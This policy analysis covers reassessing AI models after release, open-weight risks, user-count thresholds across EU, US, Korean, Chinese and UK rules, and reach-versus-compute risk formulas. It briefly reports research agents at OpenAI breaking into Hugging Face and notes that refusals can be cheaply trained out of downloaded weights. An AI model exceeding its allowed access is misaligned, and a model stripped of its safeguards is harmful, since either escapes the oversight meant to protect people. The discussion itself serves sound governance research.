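After releasing a model publicly, developers usually add features, retrain it and open it to new groups. At some point, the original assessment no longer describes the model people are using. The rules define that point in three ways.

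The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires a developer to assess catastrophic risk when a significant change in deployment, such as a new feature, "necessitates" an assessment. This test is partly circular, because the developer has to form a view of the risk before it knows whether it must assess it. Publishing the weights of a frontier model should nearly always require an assessment, but a company could argue that publishing the weights of a weak or outdated model does not.

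The Code of Practice looks at the argument for the model's safety, which new tools or more computing power can undermine. With more computing power to answer a request, a model may solve a problem in an hour that it failed to solve in a minute. This change is easy to overlook because the weights stay the same.

The state laws focus on the model and leave the test to each large developer's own framework. If a company offers a model through an API for six months and then publishes the weights, the model hasn't changed, so SB 53 clearly requires a second report only if the company's own criteria cover a change in access.

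Many small changes can add up to a large one without triggering any of the three tests. Suppose a developer assesses its public model, which scores 40 out of 100 for cyberattack skill. The developer's framework treats a gain of five points as substantial. Over the next five months, the company adds a web browser, a tool for running code and a longer time limit, then retrains the model three times. Each of these six updates adds three points, so the score rises to 58 although no single update reaches the five-point threshold.

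The developer's criterion has not applied under the state laws. Under the July text, the company could say that no new feature was enough to require an assessment and that retraining did not change how it deployed the model. A Code signatory could conclude each time that three points did not materially undermine its case. Increases in computing power add up even faster. If each of six updates lets a model use 30% more computing power per request, the last version can use nearly five times as much as the version the company assessed.

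The Code partly remedies this by having signatories update the Model Report on their most capable marketed models at least every six months. There are exceptions, for instance when the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. In the example, the AI Office would learn of the higher score about a month after the last update. The state laws require an annual review of the framework, but that review covers the company's procedures and need not include new tests of any model.

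A developer can avoid most of the problem by comparing each version with the last one it assessed, rather than the last one it released. In the example, the second update would then have triggered a new assessment, because the gain since the first assessment had reached six points. The developer would have to run the test on every update, which is practical for an automated benchmark but not for a study that takes outside experts several weeks. It could run those studies at fixed intervals, or sooner if automated benchmark scores changed.

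Someone checking a developer's classification should ask for the list of updates since the last full assessment and the current scores on the same tests. If the company has scores only for the launch version, it does not know whether its changes were substantial. None of these rules includes user growth in its list of changes, and laws based on user numbers cover it separately.

### Why downloadable weights are different

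A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot count the model's users. It can count downloads from its own page, but that figure could be far higher or far lower than the number of users. One person may download the file five times and never run it, while a hosting company may download it once and serve millions of customers. People also copy the weights from one another.

A developer cannot withdraw access to model weights that people have already downloaded. If someone finds a dangerous flaw, the developer can only publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw has good reason to keep the old copy.

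Users can also run a downloaded model without its safeguards. The classifier and stored traffic that Anthropic relied on when it released Claude Fable 5 are on the company's servers, so neither would protect a copy on someone else's computer. Refusals of harmful requests are trained into the weights, but a user with modest skill can train them away. A developer should therefore assess the most dangerous version that users could plausibly make, as Meta plans to do when it tests a model for open release.

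Several legal duties weaken once a model's weights are public. The FRONTIER Act's July text would require a framework to cover the security of "nonpublic" weights, so that duty would end for the model on release. The bill also treats unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident, but downloading public weights requires no authorisation. The developer would still have to report a catastrophe involving its model within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one had occurred, though without logs it might learn of the catastrophe from the news.

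EU law exempts providers of open models from preparing the technical file and the documentation for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on its use. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Models with systemic risk do not get the exemption. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, neither do models whose licences forbid commercial use or restrict companies above a certain number of users.

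Responsibility for altered copies is harder to assign. Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who makes the model dangerous usually doesn't have to give the AI Office any documentation. A lower threshold would cover that person, but also thousands of small businesses that adapt open models to their own work.

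The July text of the FRONTIER Act has the opposite problem, because it counts the computing power used in the original training run together with any used by a developer to fine-tune an existing model. Under a literal reading, a student who fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model might count as having trained one, and would owe a transparency report before sharing the result. The drafters probably did not intend this, and a sentence limiting the count to a developer's own computing power would remove the doubt.

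### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot tried a safeguard that does come with the weights. To limit misuse, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Its predecessor had scored 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the model ranked first among open-weight models on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

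Removing dangerous material from a model's training data is harder to undo than teaching the model to refuse. A model trained to refuse still has the underlying ability, and further training can bring it back quickly. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to find it and teach it to the model.

The effect was modest, however. The score rose 48 points over the predecessor's and would have risen 57.5 without the removal, so Moonshot prevented about a sixth of the increase. The result looks better when measured by failures, because the model fails 19% of the tasks instead of 9.5%. But a higher failure rate may mean little more than extra attempts for an attacker who can run the model unmonitored on their own machines, as often as they like.

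The effect was probably small because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot had strong commercial reasons to keep. The same method might work better against biological weapons, where a model may need specialised facts that have few other uses.

The scores also don't measure how easily someone can undo the protection, which matters most for a downloadable model. A tester could retrain the published weights on attack material and record how much computing it takes to get back to 90.5%. If it takes a few hundred dollars' worth, the removal protects mainly against people with no technical skill, whereas if it takes millions, most criminals would look for another tool.

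Moonshot published the weights 12 days after the hosted release. A developer can use such a period to watch how people misuse the hosted model and to let outsiders test it, provided it is willing to cancel the release of the weights. But 12 days is well short of the EU Code's 20 business days for most evaluations, and outside testers who can only send requests cannot try the retraining that the weights make possible.

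The case also shows the limits of national rules. If Kimi's training passed 10^26 operations, making it available to Californians would require a transparency report under SB 53. Enforcing that requirement against a company in China would be difficult, and a fine would not remove copies already downloaded. An approval law such as the MONITOR Act would be most valuable for downloadable weights, because a mistaken release cannot be undone, but it would have the least influence over developers outside the country.

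### The case for publishing weights

The features that make downloadable weights risky also give them much of their value. When Anthropic cut off its customers in June 2026, a security team with its own copy of a model could have kept working. For a hospital or a government outside the United States, depending on a foreign company's servers is itself a risk.

Running a model locally also keeps information private, so a law firm can analyse a client's documents without sending them to another company. A business with the weights can adapt the model to its work without asking permission. Competition between hosting companies tends to keep prices down, since any of them can offer the same model.

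Downloadable weights also let researchers examine a model's internal workings, retrain it to see which safeguards survive, and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. Companies change and retire hosted models, so even a recent result may be impossible to check. Only people who have the weights can produce some of the most useful evidence about the dangers of open weights.

Supporters of openness also argue that a new model should be compared with those people can already download. If three models of similar ability are public, withholding a fourth prevents little harm and still deprives people of its benefits. This argument is sound for a model that is clearly no more dangerous than existing ones, but it becomes weaker when each developer uses it in turn. If every new model is only slightly more capable than the last public one, each release looks harmless, but after ten releases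 the public has a much more dangerous model and no one has assessed the total increase. Comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the last model an independent body reviewed, would reveal that increase.

In cybersecurity, defenders need access too, and a company's vetting programme may leave out small organisations and people in countries that its government distrusts. Open weights reach all of them, but they reach attackers on the same day. Defenders then have to repair a flaw and distribute the update, while an attacker needs to find only one system that has not installed it. The partners in Project Glasswing found flaws faster than anyone could fix them. That is a reason to give defenders hosted access first and publish weights of similar ability later, once the repairs have reached most users.

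The delay can vary by model. A developer could publish the weights of a translation model immediately, since knowing more languages gives an attacker little. For a model with strong hacking skills, it could wait until outside testers had retrained a copy under secure conditions and measured what it could do without safeguards. If the model proved too dangerous, the developer could still publish a smaller version or give researchers supervised access to the full one. It should decide what to release before announcing a date for the weights, because customers will plan around the announcement and competitors may match it.

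## Mass-market release and laws that count users

A service that is already open to everyone can become subject to new duties as it gains users, because some laws apply only above a certain number of users. Most of these laws regulate the service people use, such as a chatbot or a search engine, rather than the model behind it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in AI law more widely. In places without their own frontier developer, duties usually fall on the companies that deploy, buy or host AI.

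The thresholds count different things over different periods, so a company cannot compare one headline figure with all of them.

| Rule | What it counts | Number | Counting period | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Registered business users established in the EU | 10,000 | None given | Presumption of high market impact, which the Commission weighs when deciding whether a model has systemic risk |
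| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Registered end users | No figure | None given | A further criterion in the same decision |
| EU Digital Services Act | Active users in the EU | 45 million a month | Six-month average | After designation: risk assessments, safeguards, yearly audits, data access for researchers |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Active end users and business users in the EU | 45 million a month and 10,000 a year | Each of the last three financial years | If the company also passes a financial test, presumption that it is a "gatekeeper" |
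| California AI Transparency Act, AI providers | Monthly visitors or users | More than 1 million until 30 September 2026; no minimum since | One month | Hidden marks in AI-made media and a free tool to check for them |
| California AI Transparency Act, large online platforms | Unique monthly users | More than 2 million | Preceding 12 months | From 1 January 2027, showing users where content came from |
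| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Daily users in South Korea | 1 million | Average over the last three months of the previous year | A foreign company appoints a domestic representative |
| China's draft rules on humanlike chat services | Registered users, or monthly active users | 1 million, or 100,000 | Running total, or one month | Security assessment |
| UK Online Safety Act, search services | Active UK users | More than 7 million a month | Six-month average | Once on the regulator's register: transparency reports and other duties |
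| UK Online Safety Act, services where users share content | Active UK users | More than 34 million a month, or more than 7 million if users can reshare content | Six-month average | Once on the register: the Act's strictest duties |

### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms, search engines and other intermediaries. Its strictest tier covers services that have at least 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population, and that the European Commission has designated. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces this rule, which is in Article 33.

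ChatGPT shows how long this can take. OpenAI reports the average monthly number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, calculated over six months. The average was 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, up from 11.2 million in an earlier report, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. Because use was growing so fast, the number for March alone was almost certainly above 45 million, even though the six-month average was lower. Euronews (2025) reported the next figure, 120.4 million, in October.

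In April 2026 OpenAI reported about 159 million users, and the Commission was still assessing the service, according to Brandstätter's *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (2026). The Commission designated the service on 31 August and gave OpenAI four months, until January 2027, to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. About 14 months will have passed between the first published figure above the threshold and the start of the duties. Meanwhile, the count rose to 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

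The DSA was written for older kinds of service, so the Commission also had to decide how a chatbot fits it. The law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT answers prompts in several ways, "including by searching the web", which makes it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. A chatbot with as many users but no web search would not meet this definition.

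OpenAI must now assess the risks the service poses, including those to elections, fundamental rights, children and users' mental wellbeing, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. It needs a compliance team independent of its other operations, and an outside auditor must check its compliance every year. Because OpenAI has started selling ads in ChatGPT in Europe, it must also publish an archive of them.

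*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that vetted outside researchers can also request OpenAI's data to study these risks, and that others have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the same power to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

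It is less clear whether these duties cover ordinary chats in which ChatGPT does not search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may be a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. They add that the designation does not seem to separate ChatGPT's functions, and compare it with the Commission's designation of Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging. That example can also support the conclusion that ordinary chats are not covered, since the Commission separated two functions of one app. A cautious risk assessment would cover both search and ordinary chats, especially because someone in distress is more likely to confide in the chatbot than to ask it for web results.

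A service leaves the strictest tier if it stays below 45 million users for a full year. A growing service may also face the Digital Markets Act, which limits how "gatekeeper" companies can use their market power. That law also covers search engines, and Vermeulen and Lemoine consider a gatekeeper designation for ChatGPT no longer far-fetched. The test for designation would be more demanding, because it also takes into account the company's finances and business users.

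### Ten thousand business users in the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model with 10,000 registered business users in the Union has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. This is one of the criteria in Annex XIII that the Commission takes into account when it decides whether to classify a model as having systemic risk. It must still weigh the others, which include the model's size and abilities. The provider owes the additional duties only if the Commission then decides to classify the model this way.

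Because the Act already presumes systemic risk in models above its compute threshold, the user criteria matter most for smaller models that become popular. A provider of such a model could object that popularity alone isn't enough. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) note in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* that Article 3(65) describes systemic risk as specific to "high-impact capabilities". Under Recital 111, however, a model should count as posing systemic risk if it has such capabilities "or" a significant market impact due to its reach. The recital supports the broader reading, but only the article is binding.

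The wording leaves other questions open. A model only has to be "made available" to business users, so customers who signed up but never used it may count. The Annex sets no period for counting users and does not specify whether a firm with 500 employees is one business user or 500. It also gives no number for registered end users. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, so the consolidated text is the version to cite for these criteria.

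### California's threshold lasted two months

California's AI Transparency Act helps people tell whether an image, video or sound recording came from AI. It took effect on 2 August 2026 and at first covered only providers whose systems had more than one million monthly visitors or users. On 30 September the state enacted SB 1000, which removed that minimum immediately (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). Older guides to the law still give the million-user figure, so a small company relying on them could wrongly conclude it is exempt.

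Anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California must now embed a hidden mark in the media the system generates, as far as technically feasible. The mark identifies the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation. The provider must also offer a free tool that checks for the mark. Systems that mainly serve as assistive technology are exempt until 2029. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, the original definition included systems that generate text, but the duties applied only to images, video and audio. The provider of a text-only chatbot would therefore have had no duty to mark its output, even with 100 million users.

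A second threshold applies to companies that distribute content. The California Legislature's *AB-853 California AI Transparency Act* (2025) covers social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and stand-alone search engines with more than two million unique monthly users in the preceding 12 months. From 1 January 2027, these platforms must detect standard provenance data in the content they distribute and let users inspect it. An AI company that adds a public feed of its users' pictures could count as both a provider and one of these platforms. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

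### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires a foreign company without a Korean office to appoint a representative in the country if it averaged at least one million daily users there in the last three months of the previous year. The company must also appoint one if its total revenue reached 1 trillion won or its revenue from AI services reached 10 billion won. The representative is the authorities' contact on safety matters and submits the results of required safety measures. A company that charges for its service may meet a revenue test long before it meets the user test.

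China's thresholds are much lower and apply only to services that imitate a human personality and form an emotional connection with users. Under a draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025, a provider would have to carry out a security assessment and report it to the provincial authorities when it launches such a service, and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment would cover topics including users' ages, how long they spend on the service, and how the provider responds to emergencies. These figures come from the draft, so providers need to check them against the current text.

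The UK's Online Safety Act sorts the largest services into categories. Category 1 covers services that recommend content to users and let them share content with each other. The threshold is 34 million monthly UK users, or seven million if users can forward or reshare what others post. Category 2A covers search services with more than seven million monthly UK users. Category 2B covers services with direct messaging and more than three million users.

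Ofcom, the regulator, told companies in November 2024 that a chatbot that searches several websites can count as a search service, and that one that lets people share chatbots they have made can count as a content-sharing service. The same product may therefore belong to more than one category. The additional duties start only once Ofcom has put the service on its register. For a Category 2A search service, they include transparency reports, a public summary of its risk assessment and measures against fraudulent advertising.

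### How to count users

The DSA has the most detailed guidance on counting. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) explains its departments' views, which do not bind the Commission or the courts. For a search engine, the main steps are:

1. Count everyone in the Union who submitted a query during the month and saw results. They need not have an account or be logged in.
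2. Count a person who uses both a phone and a laptop once, where possible.
3. Leave out bots, if the company has the technical means to identify them.
4. Repeat this for each of the past six months and take the average.
5. Publish the result on the service's website or app at least every six months.

The second step can't be done perfectly. According to the guidance, companies should avoid counting people twice, but the DSA gives them no grounds to track users to do so. If someone asks a question on a phone without logging in and later opens an account on a laptop, the company may reasonably count them as two people. One person with separate accounts for work and home is just as hard to spot.

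The guidance is also confusing about the period over which users are counted. Its answer on platforms refers to everyone who engaged with the service at least once in the previous six months, but the legal threshold uses a monthly average, which can be much lower. If six people each use a service in a different month, the six-month total is six but the monthly average is one. The average is the safer figure to use because it appears in the DSA itself.

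A service's registered user count can be higher or lower than its active user count, because it includes people who no longer use the service and omits those who use it without an account. China's draft uses both measures. Its threshold for monthly active users is a tenth of its threshold for registered users, so a service reaches the registered-user threshold first only if it has more than ten accounts for every monthly active user.

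Daily user counts are lower than monthly ones because most people do not use a service every day. If three million people use a chatbot each month and each uses it on half the days, it averages 1.5 million daily users. If each uses it on one day in five, the average is 600,000. Only the first average would meet South Korea's threshold.

Laws also differ in which users they count. The EU, UK and South Korean rules refer to users in their own territory. California's old rule applied to systems that were "publicly accessible" in the state and had more than one million monthly users, but it did not require those users to be Californian. California's remaining threshold of two million users does not mention location either. It is also unclear whether one exceptional month is enough to cross that threshold. A platform with 2.4 million users in one month and 1.2 million in each of the other 11 has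 passed two million "during" the year, but it averages only 1.3 million a month.

People who reach a model through another company's product are the hardest to count. Suppose a travel firm builds a booking assistant on a developer's model and ten million people use it, but the developer sees only one API customer. Under the DSA, those people are users of the travel firm's service, so the developer would probably not include them in its total. A regulator who used that total to measure the model's reach would undercount by ten million people.

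For the AI Act, Röttger and colleagues propose that every company that gives more than a set number of users access to general-purpose models should report each model's monthly users to the authority, whether or not it developed the models. They prefer this minimum to one based on staff or revenue because a small company can have many users. The travel firm would report its ten million, the developer would report its own users, and the authority would add up the figures for each model. The total would count some people twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible. They would count only people who make more than one request, to exclude those who try a model once. They would also exclude people who only see a model's output, such as readers of an AI-written article, because otherwise nearly every internet user would count.

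They expect hundreds of companies would have to report, and suggest reach might become relevant to systemic risk once a model has millions of users. Nobody can set a precise threshold yet, because there is little public information on how many people use each model. Surveys would not help much, since people may know they use ChatGPT but not which model or version answered them. Download counts cannot substitute for user counts either, for the same reasons that users of open-weight models can't be counted. The proposal is an external study for the Commission, and it leaves open whether the AI Act allows the authority to demand these reports.

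### A service that grows to 60 million users

Pebble is a hypothetical chatbot from a company in Portugal. It searches the web for every answer, makes images and has a friendly personality, and many users treat it as a companion. Of its monthly users, 76% are in the EU, 16% in the UK, 5% in South Korea, 2% in China, where it operates through a local subsidiary, and 1% elsewhere, including California. Half of its monthly users are active on an average day, and it has one registered business customer in the EU for every 1,000 users worldwide.

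The table shows when each duty begins, assuming that the Chinese draft applies as written and that Pebble counts as a search engine in the EU and a search service in the UK. It leaves out duties that depend on first access, the model's training compute or the company's revenue.

| Monthly users worldwide | The count that matters | What begins |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | No minimum | Marking of images under California's law; published EU user figures; security assessment at launch in China |
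| 1 million | 1 million users | Nothing new; California's duties began just above this point until 30 September 2026 |
| 5 million | 100,000 monthly users in China | Another Chinese security assessment |
| 10 million | 10,000 business users in the EU | Presumption of high market impact under the AI Act, but no new duty unless the Commission classifies the model |
| 40 million | 1 million daily users in South Korea | Domestic representative, if the average for the last three months of the year is this high |
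| 44 million | 7.04 million monthly users in the UK | Category 2A duties, once Ofcom adds Pebble to its register |
| 60 million | 45.6 million monthly users in the EU | Strictest tier of the DSA, if the six-month average is this high and the Commission designates Pebble |

The last row depends heavily on timing. Suppose Pebble's EU users increase by two million a month, from 35.6 million in January to 45.6 million in June, and then stay level. June's number is above the threshold, but the average for January to June is only 40.6 million. The average for July to December is 45.6 million, so Pebble publishes its first figure above the threshold about half a year after it first had that many users. The Commission then has to designate Pebble, which has four months after that to comply.

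Pebble could stay out of the strictest tier if only users who saw search results counted. If it searched the web only when a question called for it, and 60% of its EU users saw search results in a given month, its count would be about 27.4 million instead of 45.6 million. With the same mix of users, it would need nearly 99 million users worldwide to reach the threshold. A product manager who decides when the chatbot searches the web can therefore affect the company's legal duties, perhaps without knowing it.

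Duplicates matter close to a threshold. If one in 20 of Pebble's EU users appears twice in the 45.6 million, the number of people is about 43.4 million. The company may be tempted to look hard for duplicates when it is slightly over the limit and to ignore them otherwise. It can avoid suspicion of this by writing down its counting method before it nears a threshold and using that method every time. The Commission can also use data other than the company's own figure, provided it gives the company a chance to respond first.

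If a phone maker builds Pebble's model into an assistant with 20 million EU users, Pebble gains only one business user under Annex XIII, but the model would gain 20 million users in a month under the method that Röttger and colleagues propose. Pebble should therefore ask large customers for their user numbers in its contracts, even though no law in the table clearly requires it to.

The company would have to record its registered accounts, active users, daily users and business customers in each market every month. The worldwide totals that companies often announce would not have shown when any of the duties after the first million users began.

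### Harms that show at scale

Röttger and colleagues argue that some risks exist only because many people use the same model. A chatbot that leans slightly towards one side of a political question may sway a small share of its users. With a thousand users, this has little effect on anyone else, but with tens of millions it could affect public debate. The same applies to stereotypes, a tilt towards American culture, and errors about climate change. These risks can arise even if the model is not especially capable and nobody misuses it.

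They consider these harms less severe than the catastrophes people fear from the most capable models, but think the harms are almost certainly happening already. That is a plausible inference from how widely people use chatbots, but it is not a measurement, and the study does not estimate how many people have changed their minds about anything.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. The same share of its 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026 would be 1.8 million. At that rate, a service with 50,000 weekly users would have 75 such people, few enough for a small team to review each case, while one with 60 million would have 90,000.

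The estimate does not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. People in distress may turn to a chatbot because it is available at night and does not judge them, and some of them may get help as a result. To find out whether using it helps or harms people, researchers would need to follow similar people who do and do not use it. The weekly numbers also cannot be added up to get a yearly total, because the same person may appear in many weeks.

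The measurement is also uncertain. OpenAI designed the categories and detection methods itself, and it warned that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the result considerably. The result also depends on whether one counts users or messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, a third of the figure for users.

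OpenAI also tested its models on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its updated GPT-5 model behaved as the company wanted in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the previous version. Because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, the failure rate in ordinary use could be much lower, and the 9% can't be applied to the 1.2 million people to estimate how many the chatbot fails each week. The company's standard for a good response may also differ from a psychiatrist's.

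The harm from wrong answers about voting depends on the number of users as well as on the model. Suppose that, before an election, one chatbot gets a third of questions about how to vote wrong and another gets a tenth wrong. If the more accurate one answers ten times as many of these questions, it still gives three times as many wrong answers.

Error rates from a test therefore cannot show on their own which chatbot misleads the most people. Researchers would also need to know how many people asked each chatbot about voting and what they asked, since real voters' questions may differ from the test questions.

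Even a full count of wrong answers would not show whether anyone missed a deadline or went to the wrong polling place, because some people check a chatbot's answer on an official website, and an outdated answer can be harmless if the rule it describes has barely changed.

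## Should duties follow reach or capability?

For ordinary harms, such as wrong answers about voting, a rough estimate multiplies three numbers:

harm = users × rate × severity

The rate is the share of users who are harmed in a given period, and the severity is the average loss per harmed user. If one user in 10,000 loses $200 a year by following a chatbot's bad tax advice, a service with 50,000 users causes losses of $1,000 a year and one with 50 million users causes losses of $1 million. Improving the model lowers the rate, but growth can outweigh the improvement. If the larger service halves its rate and triples its users, the total loss still rises by half.

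A catastrophe needs a different calculation, because what matters is whether it happens at all. Suppose each of N users independently has the same chance, p, of causing one in a given year. The chance that a particular user does not is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at one in a million, this comes to 0.005% for 50 users, about 5% for 50,000 and 63% for a million.

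Capability affects the overall chance through p, the chance per user. If a more capable model raises p to one in a thousand, 50 users give an overall chance of about 5%, the same as 50,000 users of the weaker model. When the overall chance is small, it is close to p multiplied by the number of users, so a tenfold increase in either has the same effect. Under a rule based on only one of them, two equally risky releases can face very different duties.

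### What the formulas assume

Both formulas assume that the averages stay the same as a service grows. But early users may be enthusiasts who check a chatbot's answers, while later users trust it more. A developer that vets its first 50 users lowers p for that group. Without vetting, people who want to cause harm may be among the first to sign up.

Users do not act independently either. If someone finds a way past the safeguards and posts it online, p rises for everyone, though it falls if the developer notices the first attempt and blocks the method.

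Uncertainty about p also affects the risk. Suppose p is equally likely to be zero or two in a million. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of a catastrophe with a million users drops from 63% to 43%, because if p is zero, no number of users would produce one. Nobody has measured p for a real model, so these figures only illustrate how the risk changes with the number of users.

Neither formula covers an accident during in-house use, because with no outside users, N is zero and so is the result. Counting employees would not help much, since OpenAI's research model had only a few human users when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Counting agents would come closer, but those agents shared a message board and were far from independent.

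One solution is to add a separate chance, q, that a catastrophe starts inside the company. The total for N outside users becomes 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^N. If q is 1% and p is one in a million, the total is 1.005% with 50 outside users, almost all of it from in-house use. With a million outside users, the total rises to about 64%, and they account for almost all of it. Limiting a release therefore reduces only the risk from outside users, which may be the smaller part of the total when the release is very small.

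### The case for reach

Reach is a suitable basis for duties that address consumer and social harms, because those harms depend partly on how many people use a system. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, advises lawmakers to choose a threshold that matches the purpose of the rule. If they are worried about large-scale disruption from the adoption of AI, the report says that a threshold based on impact, such as the number of commercial users, is appropriate. It adds that impact also depends on the kind of use. A hiring tool used by 200 employers may therefore deserve more scrutiny than a game with two million players.

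A user threshold also spares small services expenses they may be unable to afford. Suppose a yearly outside audit costs $500,000. A service with 45 million users would pay about one cent per user, while one with 5,000 users would pay $100 per user, which might force it to close. Auditing the smaller service would also protect far fewer people.

Reach is fairly easy to observe when a developer hosts the model. Companies already count users for investors and advertisers, so one that publicly claims 60 million users would struggle to justify reporting 40 million to a regulator. Outsiders can also check the reported figure against app downloads and web traffic. User counts stay meaningful when training methods improve, whereas a compute threshold can become outdated within a few years.

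### The case against reach

The main weakness of a user count is that it is available only after release. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after the veto of SB 1047, defends compute thresholds partly on the ground that regulators can measure many of the alternatives only after deployment, when it may be too late. In a discussion of robots, Liu's *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) describes the wider problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easiest to shape before people fully know its consequences, and harder to control once they depend on it.

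How much the delay matters depends on the harm. A regulator that acts six months late can still prevent most of the effect if a chatbot slightly distorts political debate, but acting that late may be useless if a model helps someone release a virus. Some duties also need to apply before deployment. Bommasani and colleagues note that a developer can hardly take care over its training data if it learns only after deployment that a rule applies.

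A company that adds a model to an app with 500 million users, for example, knows before launch that it will pass most thresholds, so a law could count expected users as well as actual ones. A start-up's forecast would be much less reliable, and companies would have reason to guess low. The law could require them to keep their forecasts and explain large errors.

A user count is also a poor measure of dangerous abilities. A translation app with 100 million users may be harmless, while Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations because of its ability to hack.

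Companies can also manipulate the user count. A developer could split a chatbot into two brands, each just below the threshold, or sell access through other companies whose users it doesn't count. Lawmakers can reduce this by counting users across all services under common ownership, or across all services that use the same model, but the second total requires data from many companies. A service with 44 million users is unlikely to turn customers away to avoid an audit, because the customers are worth more than the audit costs. It is more likely to choose a counting method that gives a lower number.

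Finally, a count of users misses models that have none outside the company, and nobody can make a reliable count for downloadable weights.

### The incentive to stay in-house

If duties start at release, a developer can avoid them by not releasing its best model. It could use that model for its own research and sell an older one. The public would lose a useful product, and outside researchers could not examine the model, but the risks of in-house use would remain.

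The incentive to keep a model in-house comes mainly from duties that start with the first outside user. A threshold of 45 million users creates little such incentive, because a company can release a model to 40 million people without reaching it.

Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to keep models in-house by attaching duties to internal use as well. The incentive depends on how much more a company must do to release a model than to use it internally. Suppose a law requires ten weeks of tests before release and none before internal use, so keeping the model in-house saves ten weeks. If the law also requires eight weeks of the same tests before broad internal use, and the company can reuse the results for release, keeping the model in-house saves only two weeks.

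The incentive to keep a model in-house to avoid release duties may be weak. Most developers need revenue to pay for computing, and assessments costing a few million dollars will rarely outweigh the sales from a leading model. The incentive is stronger when a model is especially valuable in-house, for example because it speeds up AI research, or when a release could lead to lawsuits or a government order. There is no clear example of release duties keeping a model in-house. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and still published the model's system card.

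Several proposals would nevertheless narrow the difference between the two sets of duties. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment (ARI, 2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add model-containment language to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026).

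The July version of that bill would already have required large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day.

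Duties on internal use are harder to enforce, because no customer will notice a breach and a company may keep describing broad internal use as an experiment.

### Training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is the best available first filter for finding models that deserve scrutiny. Compute tends to rise with capability, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. A company that cuts compute to stay below a threshold will usually get a weaker model. Because computing is expensive, a threshold also spares developers with small budgets.

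Outsiders can sometimes check how much computation a training run used. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 processor working at its full rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy 20,000 of these processors for about six months. A company renting the computers to the developer would almost certainly notice a run of this size, and could confirm it without seeing the model.

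Heim and Koessler propose that models above a compute threshold get closer scrutiny, including tests for dangerous abilities, and that the results, not compute alone, determine the safeguards. A law could require some precautions from the start, as long as the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. Transformer supports a similar two-stage system because testing every new model would be too expensive for many start-ups.

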